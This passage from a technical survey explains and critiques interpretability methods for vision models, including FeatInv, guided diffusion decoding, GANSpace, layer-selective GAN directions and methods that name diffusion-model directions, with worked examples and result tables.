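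Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, keep the positions and use a diffusion model that already exists. For ResNet50, the method works as follows:

1. The classifier processes an image up to its last grid of activations before pooling, which has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers.
2. Bilinear upsampling stretches the grid to 32 × 32 positions by interpolating between neighbours.
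3. A small convolutional encoder reduces the 2,048 channels to 320, the format that the diffusion model uses internally.
4. A ControlNet, which contains trainable copies of blocks of the diffusion model, processes the result and adds its outputs to those of the original blocks.
5. The diffusion model, a small version of Stable Diffusion called MiniSD, turns random noise into a 256×256 picture in 50 steps.

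MiniSD normally follows a text prompt. Here the prompt is always the same request for a detailed, professional image, so it contains nothing about the photograph. MiniSD stays frozen, and only the encoder and the ControlNet are trained, using photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The layers that connect the ControlNet to MiniSD start at zero, so training begins with MiniSD's normal behaviour. Training takes 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors and must be repeated for each new network or layer.

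The training loss is the usual diffusion loss, the error in predicting the noise. It does not compare the activations of the generated picture with the original ones, so Neukirch and colleagues measured the match afterwards on 10,000 reconstructions, ten for each class. They compared the original network, ResNet50, with two more modern ones: ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional, and SwinV2, a vision transformer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two activation vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. The table gives its median over all positions. Top-1 agreement is the share of reconstructions for which the classifier's first choice is the same as for the original photograph. Top-5 agreement is the share for which that original first choice is among the classifier's top five.

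| Network | Activations | Cosine similarity | Top-5 (top-1) agreement | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full grid | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | full grid | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | pooled | 0.09 | 47% (22%) | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 42% (18%) | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 47% (23%) | 36.2 |

With full grids, the reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resemble the originals in content, layout, colour and many details. Those from ResNet50 usually get the content and layout right but match colours and textures less well. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the networks' activations.

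They describe the alignment as very good, but a cosine similarity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees, and 0.40 to about 66 degrees. The reconstructions therefore often lead to the same class through quite different activations, which makes them plausible images with related activations rather than true samples from p(x | L(x) = a).

The 22% agreement for ResNet50's pooled activations is a failure of the decoder, because the pooled activations still determine the class. All three networks pool the grid in the next step and compute the class scores from the pooled values alone. An image with the same pooled values as the original would therefore get the same scores, and a perfect decoder would reach 100% agreement from either the grid or the pooled values. The decoder may do poorly because a ControlNet is designed for spatial input, and the pooled version gives it the same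 vector at all 32 × 32 positions. Bordes and colleagues obtained pictures very close to the originals from pooled vectors of the same length, though from a differently trained network.

Pooling removes information about where things are, so the loss of layout is expected. Allakhverdov and colleagues also found that, for the same architecture, activations with a finer spatial grid retain more visual information. But the size of the gap in the table mostly reflects how well this decoder uses each input.

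### Showing one concept with FeatInv-Viz

Some methods find concepts in a layer automatically and leave the analyst to work out what they mean. FeatInv-Viz helps by weakening one concept in the activations and showing what changes in the picture. Neukirch and colleagues take their concepts from a method that splits each activation vector φ into a sum of parts, φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + …, with one part for each concept and one for whatever is left over. Each concept may cover several directions instead of just one. To show concept c, they keep all the other parts and scale its own part to 25%:

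φ′ = Σ φᵢ (over all i ≠ c) + 0.25 · φ_c

For example, if a position has only two activations, (8, 3), and the concept lies along the first, the new activations are (2, 3). FeatInv decodes both versions from the same random seed, so the noise is identical. The difference between the two pictures at each pixel is the Euclidean distance between their red, green and blue values. Neukirch and colleagues repeat this with five seeds and take the median at each pixel, which gives a 256×256 map.

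They applied this to ConvNeXt's activations for the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, with three concepts. The maps for four photographs highlighted the sky or background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. These maps are much finer than those made the usual way, by stretching a coarse map of concept strength over the image. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthened activations exceed any in the decoder's training data.

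Using the same seed ensures that the change in activations causes the change in the picture, but how the picture changes still depends on the generator. If a weaker bird concept makes a different background more plausible, the generator may redraw the background too, and the map will highlight pixels that have little to do with the bird. The changed activations may also be unlike those of any real image, and Neukirch and colleagues say that the method needs a way to detect this. A useful check would be to feed the second picture back into the classifier and measure whether the concept's part has fallen to about a quarter.

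### Two decoders that need no training

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid training a decoder by comparing activations while the picture is being generated. They use Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version z of the image. At each step t, the method goes through these operations:

1. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise ε in the current version zₜ. Subtracting it gives an early estimate of the finished image: ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ.
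2. Stable Diffusion's own decoder turns ẑ₀ into a picture x̂, and the network under study computes L(x̂).
3. The loss is the squared distance to the target activations, ‖L(x̂) − a‖².
4. The gradient of this loss with respect to zₜ, multiplied by a weight, changes the noise prediction, so that the next version leads to a picture with activations closer to a.

A single pass through 1,000 steps does not get close enough, so Shirahama and colleagues repeat each of the first five steps 1,000 times, because these steps fix the layout, and each later step eight times. The resulting 12,960 rounds take about two and a half hours per image. Once trained, FeatInv needs about four seconds on a different graphics processor.

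The extra time brings the activations much closer to the target. Across 200 photographs, the average squared distance in the pooled activations of ResNet-50 was 8.6, compared with 277 for the trained decoder of Bordes and colleagues and 70.7 for the nearest real photograph in the dataset. Shirahama and colleagues keep the best picture from each run, but even the final pictures averaged 24.4. Bordes and colleagues found in their own evaluation that, among 50,000 images, the original was nearly always the closest match to their samples. This is compatible with the large distance they had here, because the closest image can still be far away.

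Matching the target activations more closely did not reliably produce better pictures. Three graduate students rated the pictures from 1 (unrecognizable) to 4 (acceptably similar to the original). For everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection, the guided method averaged 2.22 and the trained decoder 1.86. For photographs from ImageNet, which the decoder had been trained on, both averaged 2.40. Some pictures had activations very close to the target but showed a wolf with broken anatomy or an unrecognizable fox. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that such pictures may reveal weaknesses in the network under study. They may also be a side effect of the search, as in activation maximization.

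The remaining distance can show that no natural image is likely to have the target activations. CLIP is a pair of networks that encode images and captions in a shared space. The average squared distance after guidance was 0.08 when the target was the encoding of a real image, but 2.48 when it was the encoding of a caption, rescaled to the typical length of an image's encoding. The pictures generated from captions matched them only slightly. Shirahama and colleagues conclude that no real images have encodings near those of the captions. An analyst could check artificially changed activations, such as those in FeatInv-Viz, in the same way.

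*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Diffusion Steering Lens, which decodes the contribution of a single component instead of a whole layer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector. Each block of the network adds to these vectors the outputs of several attention heads, which pass information between patches, and of a small network called an MLP. Takatsuki and colleagues studied a CLIP encoder with 768 heads, 16 in each of its 48 blocks. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 already contains a diffusion decoder for this encoder's final output, so the method needs no further training.

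To show what one head contributes, they run the network on the image and on random noise and record the head's output in each case, x and x*. In the run on noise, they then replace x* with

x* + 100 · (x − x*)

which exaggerates whatever the head adds for this image. They hold all later heads and MLPs at their values for noise, so these cannot react to the change, and the decoded picture shows only the head's direct effect. An older method, the Diffusion Lens, decodes an intermediate result without this exaggeration. It worked for the running total of all components, which began to resemble the input around block 30, but for single heads it mostly gave similar pictures unrelated to the input.

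Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by removing heads from the network. The network's output tended to change more when they removed heads whose pictures resembled the input, although some of these heads had little effect, possibly because later components compensated. This relationship was weaker for the Diffusion Lens. The test is partly circular because the network's own output is used both to produce the pictures and to measure the effect of removing heads.

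Their second test depends more on what the pictures show. They pasted a flower onto photographs and asked a separate vision-language model which heads' pictures clearly showed a flower. Removing these heads one after another moved the output back towards that of the photograph without the flower. The shift was larger than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads, and almost as large as when they removed heads chosen by their measured effect. Clocks, cars and other objects gave similar results. This is good evidence that the pictures identify relevant heads, but the factor of 100 may distort what a head contributes, and the decoder can add artifacts. The method also only works for encoders that already have a diffusion decoder.

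### How much of the picture comes from the generator

A pretrained diffusion model can draw a convincing bird without any activations, so realism is no evidence that the bird's details come from the network. Neukirch and colleagues ran two comparisons that bear on this. In one, they showed the pictures made from each network's activations to the other networks. In the other, they gave MiniSD only a class name and its broader category, such as "tench" and "cyprinid", and classified the resulting pictures. The table gives top-5 agreement, with top-1 in brackets:

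| Source of the pictures | Classified by ResNet50 | Classified by ConvNeXt | Classified by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50's activations | 87% (63%) | 85% (60%) | 87% (65%) |
| ConvNeXt's activations | 92% (72%) | 94% (76%) | 95% (80%) |
| SwinV2's activations | 94% (77%) | 95% (79%) | 95% (81%) |
| Class name only | 89% (68%) | 92% (71%) | 93% (72%) |

Neukirch and colleagues take the agreement between networks as a sign of robustness. The agreement shows that the pictures contain objects other networks recognize, rather than patterns that affect only one network, but it doesn't show that they reflect anything specific to the network that supplied the activations. ResNet50 agrees more often with pictures made from SwinV2's activations (77%) than with those made from its own (63%), so the score seems to depend mainly on how clearly a picture shows its class.

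The results with class names confirm that a high score requires little information. A name carries only about 10 bits, enough to select one of 1,000 classes, but for ResNet50, pictures made from names score slightly higher than reconstructions from 100,352 activations. For SwinV2, the reconstructions score higher, with 81% against 72%. The scores are not fully comparable, because a picture made from a name only has to be classified as the named class, while a reconstruction has to reproduce the classifier's first choice for a real photograph, which may be ambiguous or misclassified.

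Despite these results, FeatInv seems to transmit more than the class. MiniSD receives the same prompt every time, so a reconstruction can match the layout of a particular photograph only through the photograph's activations or by chance. When Neukirch and colleagues replaced part of one image's grid with part of another's, the picture changed mainly in the corresponding area, which a class name could not achieve. The comparisons don't show how many of the finer details come from the activations. Measuring the cosine similarity between a photograph and a picture made from its class name would show how much of the 0.40 for ResNet50 the class alone can explain.

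Researchers who reconstruct what people see from brain scans have the same problem, with brain activity in place of a layer's activations. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested methods that translate brain activity into codes for a diffusion model. They shuffled the brain data so that it contained no information about the images, generated five pictures for each image and kept the one most similar to the target, as an earlier study had done. The results still looked convincing. When people had viewed simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures of something else. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, explains that as the output depends less on the brain signal, it approaches the generator's typical picture of the inferred class.

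*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) measures the value of such a picture by dividing the probability of a convincing result when the picture reflects the signal by its probability when it does not. In the paper's illustration, a realistic picture appears 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so realism has a ratio of only 1.06. If the test is to pick the right original out of 100 candidates, the probabilities might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90. For FeatInv, the other 99 candidates should come from the same class as the original, since otherwise the class alone would be enough to find it. Decoding shuffled activations would show how often the method passes by chance.

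Such a test also needs a similarity measure that the decoder did not optimize. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe reconstructions from decoded CLIP features that looked quite different from their targets. Measured with the same CLIP features, the reconstructions were closer to the right image than to a random one about 75% of the time, but measured by pixels, the rate was near the 50% expected by chance. Similarly, the distance of 8.6 that Shirahama and colleagues report shows that their search found images with the right activations, but not that the images resemble the original.

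*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) uses no pretrained generator and instead adjusts an image directly until its activations match a target. Even when noise had reduced the target activations' correlation with the original ones to 0.3, images recovered from the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the original images. Without a generator trained on other images, the detail must have come from the activations and the network itself. FeatInv decodes a much later layer, where less of this detail is likely to survive and the generator has more to fill in. The result also suggests that an area that looks the same in both FeatInv-Viz pictures may still have had different activations, since activations can change this much with so little effect on the image.

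## Finding and naming directions inside a generator

FeatInv-Viz starts from concepts that another method has found in a classifier's layer. Researchers can also search a generator's latent space for directions. If they know which concept they want, they can collect labelled examples of it, as they would for a concept activation vector. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, object that needing labels or pretrained models severely restricts what such a search can find. For example, it would find a direction that makes a market more festive only if someone thought to look for one. Unsupervised searches instead choose directions by a numerical property, and someone has to work out afterwards what each direction means.

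### Directions that change a layer most

The codes of a GAN usually come from a distribution that is equally wide in every direction, so the codes alone give no hint as to which directions matter. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, therefore look at the activations that the codes produce in an early layer of the generator. For BigGAN, a GAN that generates photographs of a chosen class, their method has four steps:

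1. They draw many random codes zⱼ and record the activations of each at the chosen layer.
2. They apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations. After the first component, which follows the greatest variation, each later one covers the most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. For each component, they calculate how far along it the activations of every code lie, which gives a coordinate xⱼ. They then look for the latent direction u that best predicts the codes from these coordinates, by minimizing Σⱼ ‖u·xⱼ − zⱼ‖².
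4. To edit an image, they move its code along u.

For example, suppose the code has three independent numbers with variance 1, and the layer multiplies them by 3, 1 and 0.1. The activations then have variances of 9, 1 and 0.01, so the first principal component lies along the first axis. The coordinate is x = 3z₁, and the regression gives u = (1/3, 0, 0). GANSpace therefore picks the first axis of the code, which is the direction to which the layer responds most strongly.

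StyleGAN, another GAN, turns z into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers and then feeds w into every layer. Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA directly to w, so they don't need the regression.

The order of the components is meaningful. In every model explored, large changes of layout and viewpoint were limited to the first 20 components, and later ones changed appearance and detail. For pictures of cats, holding the first eight coordinates fixed and randomizing the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same while the cat and the background changed. When eight randomly chosen directions were held fixed instead, almost everything changed.

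A direction with a large effect may not represent a single concept. The second component for faces mixed head rotation with gender. Härkönen and colleagues obtained a relatively pure rotation by applying the change only to the first three layers of StyleGAN, but this did not separate other mixtures. For example, making a car sportier also put it on an open road. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits improved when they replaced PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for components that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

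GANSpace finds directions first, and a user names them afterward by moving sliders in a small program and looking at the pictures. A name may not fit every class, because a direction that makes BigGAN's pictures bluer can look like winter in one class and night in another.

*EigenGAN* (2021) avoids searching for directions by building a separate set of perpendicular directions into each layer of the generator. These directions acquire meaning during training, so the method does not help an analyst who wants to understand a generator that somebody else has already trained.

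### Directions that leave a layer nearly unchanged

Schwettmann and colleagues doubt that principal components capture the changes that people notice most. They also found that random directions tend to alter many features of a picture at once. They wanted directions that make a few recognizable changes, without deciding beforehand what those changes should be. Their solution is to hold one layer of the generator as still as possible. For a code z, a class y and a layer ℓ, they look for

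d = arg min ‖G_ℓ(z + d, y) − G_ℓ(z, y)‖², with ‖d‖ = 1

where G_ℓ is the part of the generator up to layer ℓ. The fixed length is necessary because otherwise the best solution would be d = 0, which changes nothing.

They call the result a layer-selective direction. The name is easy to misread. A direction that is selective for layer ℓ leaves that layer nearly unchanged, and whatever it does to the image has to come about elsewhere. (Researchers who train probes use "selectivity" in an unrelated sense.)

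In the toy layer, a step (d₁, d₂, d₃) changes the activations by a squared distance of 9d₁² + d₂² + 0.01d₃², so a unit step gives 9 along the first axis, 1 along the second and 0.01 along the third. The method therefore picks the third axis, while GANSpace picks the first. For any linear layer, both methods rank directions by how much they change the activations, but the method picks from the bottom of the ranking and GANSpace from the top.

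Separate searches at different layers could easily find the same direction. If the toy layer follows an earlier layer, diag(2, 0.5, 0.1), and multiplies that layer's three outputs by 1.5, 2 and 1, both layers respond least to the third axis, so separate searches would return it twice. Schwettmann and colleagues prevent this by working from the last layer to the first and requiring every new direction to be perpendicular to all directions already chosen for later layers. In the example, they would choose the third axis for the later layer and the second for the earlier one, where its squared change is 0.25. At the end, they add some directions perpendicular to all the others, to include kinds of change that the procedure would otherwise exclude.

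Schwettmann and colleagues find several directions per layer by starting gradient descent from different random vectors, and the rule does not require these directions to be perpendicular. Different starting vectors would not produce several directions in the toy layer, because every start leads to the third axis or its opposite if the descent runs long enough. The method can find different directions for the same layer only if many directions affect the layer equally little, or if the descent gets stuck or stops early. The first condition can hold exactly in BigGAN.

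### How the image changes when a layer does not

In a simple generator, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so a step that left one layer's activations exactly the same would not change the image. A layer-selective direction would then have a visible effect only because it changes that layer's activations slightly and later layers can amplify the difference.

BigGAN, introduced by Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, feeds the code into later layers as well as the first, so that it can directly influence features at different resolutions. For 128×128-pixel images, it divides the code's 120 numbers into six chunks of 20. The first layer receives one chunk, and each of the five blocks after it receives another, which sets how strongly the block scales and shifts its activations.

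The first layer therefore cannot respond to 100 of the 120 numbers. Any unit vector confined to these 100 numbers leaves the layer's activations unchanged, while the later blocks change the picture. The objective is the same for all such vectors, so gradient descent keeps the random starting values there. A direction selective for the first layer is then essentially a random direction that cannot affect what that layer contributes, except that it must be perpendicular to the directions for later layers.

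By the last block, however, all 120 numbers have entered the network, and little processing remains before the image is finished. Holding this block fixed nearly fixes the image, so its directions should have the weakest visible effects.

A deeper version, BigGAN-deep, passes the entire code of 128 numbers to the first layer and to every block. The first layer therefore receives every part of the code, but a direction can still affect this layer weakly and later blocks strongly. Schwettmann and colleagues name only the BigGAN architecture, so either explanation may apply to their experiments. Härkönen and colleagues provide separate evidence that the later inputs matter. When they kept the original code for BigGAN's early layers and used another code from some layer onwards, the style of the picture changed, and later switches produced more superficial changes.

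Schwettmann and colleagues find each direction with a step of length 1, but they generate the pictures that people see with a step of 6. This is a very large step, because BigGAN is trained on codes with a standard deviation of 1 along any direction. The toy layer is linear, so the change along its third axis only grows from 0.1 to 0.6. A real generator is not linear, so a layer that barely responds to a step of 1 may respond strongly to a step of 6, and the search does not check for this.

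### Asking people what changed

Schwettmann and colleagues used a BigGAN trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. They chose 64 random codes and computed 20 directions for each, or 1,280 in total. They applied every direction in four classes: cottage, kitchen, lake and medina (an outdoor market). This gave 5,120 pairs of pictures, one before and one after a step along the direction. For each pair, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote one or two sentences about the main changes in composition and style. At six cents each, the descriptions cost about $307.

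Most descriptions mentioned more than one thing. One worker wrote that snow had appeared on a cottage, that the sky was now electric blue with eerie dark clouds, and that it looked colder. A program reduced this to the words "snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud, cold". It also removed class names such as "lake" and assigned decreases to the opposite direction, so "less green" counted as "green" for that direction. This left 2,800 different words, of which 1,372 occurred more than once and 122 occurred in all four classes. Among the most frequent words, 48% named attributes such as "warmer", 32% named objects, and 20% described geometry, such as a change of angle.

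To find out whether layer-selective directions were worth the trouble, the researchers compared 600 of them with 600 directions from GANSpace and 600 random ones. All had the same length, and ten people described each direction:

| Directions | Different words | Different three-word sequences | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 22,938 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 26,466 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
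| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 31,307 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

BLEU measures how many words and word sequences different people's descriptions share. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning. Descriptions of layer-selective directions have the lowest BLEU score and the highest BERTScore. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that people saw the same changes but described them in different words.

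This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A larger vocabulary can also mean that people disagreed about a confusing change, which would lower BLEU too. Only the BERTScore result counts against this reading, and there the lead over random directions is 0.018, with no margin of error given. GANSpace does worse than random directions on the same measure. Its directions came from only the first three layers, and at a fixed step length the strongest directions may change the picture so much that people describe different things. In the toy layer, a step of 6 changes the activations by 18 along GANSpace's axis and by 0.6 along the layer-selective one. The methods' scores may therefore differ partly because the methods changed the pictures by different amounts.

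### One direction for each word

A direction described as "snow, sky, dark, cold" is not yet a direction for snow. To get one, Schwettmann and colleagues assume that directions add up like words in a list:

d(tall red building) ≈ d(tall) + d(red) + d(building)

They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since "red" means a different colour in "red hair" than in "red brick". With this assumption, finding the directions for single words is a regression problem. Let W be a table with one row per description and one column per word, containing a 1 where the description uses the word and a 0 elsewhere. Let D contain the direction that belongs to each description. The unknown table E has one row per word, and each row is the distilled direction for that word. They choose E to minimize

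‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖²

which has the exact solution E = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀD. The first term asks the directions of the words in a description to add up to the direction people saw. The second term, which makes this a ridge regression, penalizes long vectors.

A case with two descriptions shows the effect of λ. One person describes the direction (1, 1) as "snow, dark", and another describes (1, 0) as "snow". With λ = 0, the solution is snow = (1, 0) and dark = (0, 1). The regression has attributed the second coordinate to darkness, since it was missing when people mentioned only snow. With λ = 1, the results are different:

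| λ | snow | dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 100 | (0.0195, 0.0097) | (0.0097, 0.0098) |

At λ = 1, both vectors are shorter, the snow direction also darkens the picture a little, and the dark direction adds some snow. A larger step compensates for the shorter vectors but not for the mixing. At λ = 100, the regression no longer separates the words and only adds up the directions that people described with each one. The snow direction points almost exactly along (2, 1), the sum of the two directions described with "snow". The dark direction points almost exactly along (1, 1), so it adds as much snow as darkness.

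Schwettmann and colleagues set λ to 100 in their experiments. The penalty's relative strength depends on how often a word occurs. If each of the two descriptions occurred 100 times, λ = 100 would give the same result as λ = 1 does above. But most words are much rarer. Only 152 occurred more than 20 times across all 5,120 descriptions, and for a word with 20 occurrences, the penalty is five times the word's own entry in WᵀW. Its distilled direction is probably close to a plain average of the directions that people described with it. Averaging can still isolate a concept if the accompanying words vary enough. For example, it can cancel out the sky if snow appears with a dark sky in one picture and a bright one in another, but it leaves in cold blue light if that almost always accompanies snow.

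Some penalty helps because the 1,280 cottage descriptions contain 1,166 different words. Without a penalty, the regression would have nearly as many unknown directions as descriptions and would fit chance patterns in the wording, and if two words always occurred together, it would have no unique solution. A larger λ reduces this noise but increases mixing, and words that occur often need a smaller penalty.

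The resulting vocabulary includes concepts a researcher might not have listed. On Schwettmann and colleagues' project page, "festive" adds people and decorations to a market, and "welcoming" adds chairs and supplies to a kitchen. Some directions work in reverse. Subtracting "winter" produces a spring scene, and subtracting "blue" adds orange, its complementary colour.

### Do people recognize the concepts?

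To test the distilled directions, Schwettmann and colleagues showed people a picture and four edited versions of it. One version used the direction for a named concept, such as "tree", and the other three used different directions from the vocabulary. Participants chose the version that matched the name, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. The researchers tested each concept on three codes with five people each. They ran the test under three conditions:

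| Condition | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New codes, same class | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| New class | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Two concepts combined | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The first result is good evidence that many of the directions do what their names suggest, though recognition rates varied a lot between concepts. Among the 20 most frequent words of each class, people recognized attributes in 79% of cases, objects in 64% and geometry in 47%. They always recognized "green" on cottages, but recognized "angle" in kitchens only 13% of the time. Nearly all the frequent attributes concern colour or light, which are easy to see in any picture.

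The paper also reports that people recognized 94% of the concepts more often than by guessing, but that threshold is easy to pass. With 15 answers per concept, four correct ones are enough to exceed 25%, and pure guessing would achieve that for about 54% of concepts. The average accuracy of 0.66 is more informative, and an automatic test gave a similar result. For the 20 most frequent concepts in each class, a linear classifier distinguished pictures with the concept added from pictures with another concept added in 73% to 80% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. Both people and the classifier got a little over half of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy.

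In the second condition, the researchers learned a direction from one class and applied it to another. People chose the right picture in 39% of cases on average, which contradicts the researchers' statement that people still recognized the concept "a majority of the time". Accuracy was still above chance, so the concepts do carry over to some extent, and it was highest when people had used the word for both classes. The failures partly reflect the limits of what the generator can draw. For example, a lake scene contains little that a direction for kitchen appliances could change. There were also striking successes, such as snow in a medina, although none of the medina descriptions mentioned snow.

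The third condition tested whether concepts can be combined by averaging two directions, such as those for "mountain" and "dark". Two of the three wrong pictures contained one of the two named concepts, and the third contained neither. A participant who reliably recognized only one concept would have to guess between two pictures and would be right half the time. Participants' accuracy was 0.44, which is below that level and so is not evidence that they typically saw both concepts. Averaging also halves the step along each direction, which makes both changes harder to see. Pairs of concepts did about equally well whether or not they had occurred together in a description, which suggests that combinations are not limited to those in the data.

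None of these tests used a vocabulary made from random or GANSpace directions. Random directions would also produce descriptions, which the regression would turn into one direction per word. The accuracy of 0.66 therefore supports combining free descriptions with regression, but it doesn't show that layer-selective directions were necessary. The tests also covered only the generator and didn't relate its directions to another network's decisions, as StylEx does for image classifiers.

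The method also worked on a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, where people recognized about 61% of changes to lakes and barns. People used only 867 different words for this generator's lake pictures, compared with 1,167 for those of the generator trained on Places. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's lakes are less varied. The number of different words people use could therefore be a rough measure of how much variety a generator has learned.

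### Newer searches in diffusion models

In text-to-image diffusion models, the prompt fixes the subject but leaves much of the picture open. Newer methods search for directions in this remaining variation. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and encodes them with CLIP. It applies PCA to the encodings, as GANSpace does to activations. For each component, it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the diffusion model that shifts a picture's encoding along that component. The analyst can turn each adapter up or down like a slider. Finding 64 sliders takes less than two hours on one graphics processor. Because the components come from CLIP, the method can only find variation that CLIP's encodings capture. When the face recognition network FaceNet replaced CLIP, the sliders controlled details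 such as age and facial appearance.

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) finds directions without an external encoder. The method takes two pictures generated from the same prompt, adds noise to the first, and has the diffusion model predict the clean picture. It then calculates how the vector for one word of the prompt would have to change to move the prediction towards the second picture. After 10,000 such calculations, it reduces the results to a few directions with PCA or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Differences between the two pictures that the word cannot influence do not affect the calculated change.

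They also tested the search against a known answer, which no one can do with a large generator. They trained a small diffusion model on squares, triangles and circles whose size, colour and position varied in controlled ways. The search recovered 94% to 97% of the true space of variation. For circles, however, it found eight dimensions instead of the true six, so some of what it returned was not real variation of the concept.

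*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trains sparse autoencoders on activations from four blocks of the denoising network in SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, with 5,120 directions per block. An analyst can add one of these directions in a chosen area of the picture while the model generates it. One block's directions mainly influenced composition, another's influenced details, and a third's influenced style. This again assigns kinds of change to layers, but here the direction acts in the layer itself. With about 20,000 directions in total, describing each one by hand is impractical.

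### Letting models supply the names

Gandikota and colleagues replaced the 2021 annotators with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each slider, they showed it several pairs of pictures, with and without the slider's effect, and asked it to identify the change. Showing several pairs at once is an advantage over the earlier procedure, in which each worker saw one pair and regression was used later to find what the pairs had in common.

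No test checked whether each slider produces the change its name describes. In the user studies, people compared sets of pictures and judged which set was more varied, useful or creative. For example, they found the sliders' pictures more diverse than those of the unmodified model in 72% of comparisons. The four-picture test from 2021 would work for checking the names without modification.

Research on image encoders gives some idea of how such names go wrong. A common approach is to collect the images that activate a direction most strongly and ask a model what they share. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for instance, does this with GPT-5.5 and the top 25 images for each direction. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with a more direct one, in which they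 feed a blank white image into the encoder of a vision-language model, add the direction to the encoder's activations, and ask the language model what it sees.

They check a name by having a diffusion model draw it. If the name is right, the drawn pictures should activate the direction more strongly than random photographs do. For the encoder of Gemma 3, they did so in 68% of comparisons for names from the blank image and in 79% for names from the top images with their active regions highlighted. Combining the two methods gave 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Names from the blank image also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

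Although the top images gave better names on average, they sometimes led to names for things that only appeared alongside what the direction represented. A direction for thin branches got a name about a bird perched on a branch, because birds kept appearing in the same photographs. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions on which the two methods differed most in one of their measures. For 125 of them, the names from highlighted top images described an animal when the direction represented a background. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this to 23. The 300 are not a typical sample, so the error must be rarer overall. Before-and-after pairs from a generator should be less prone to it, since the bird is present in both pictures and only the branches change. If the direction changes both the bird and the branches, the model may still name only the more conspicuous one.

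Other methods start with a name, so nobody has to interpret the direction afterwards. *SCALEX* takes its vectors from the narrowest layer of a diffusion model while the model processes a prompt such as "a doctor" or "a female doctor". The distances between these vectors show the model's default associations. The vectors for "chef", "construction worker" and "police officer" were closer to those for the male versions of the prompts than to those for the female versions, and the model also generated few images of women for such professions. But a vector can contain features the prompt doesn't mention. If the model consistently gives female doctors a different age or background, the vector includes that difference, and *SCALEX* deliberately counts such features as part of what the model has learned.

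Allada and Yanardag (2026), in *RankT2I*, ask a vision-language model for hundreds of possible changes to a type of picture, and then find out which ones an image editor can carry out. For dresses, "hot pink" worked and "tulip hem" did not. They score each suggestion t on several pictures by averaging

[CLIP(edited, t) − CLIP(original, t)] · CLIP(edited, original)

The first factor measures how much better the picture fits the description after the edit, and the second measures how much of the original is left. Suppose an edit raises the fit from 0.20 to 0.30 and the new picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the old one. The score is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09. An edit that raises the fit to 0.32 but replaces most of the picture, leaving a similarity of 0.5, scores 0.06. The method then builds a list one suggestion at a time, and a suggestion adds little if the list already contains a similar one.

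Allada and Yanardag report that their method, *RankT2I*, finds more varied and more interpretable changes than SliderSpace, which found two directions for landscapes that both seemed to add rows to a field of grass. Some of their measures favour *RankT2I* because they use CLIP, which also selected the suggestions, but others use separate models that answer questions about the pictures. The larger difference is that *RankT2I* can only find changes that the vision-language model suggested. Searching with labels has the same limitation, though *RankT2I* works from a much longer list.

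## Linking a generator's directions to a classifier

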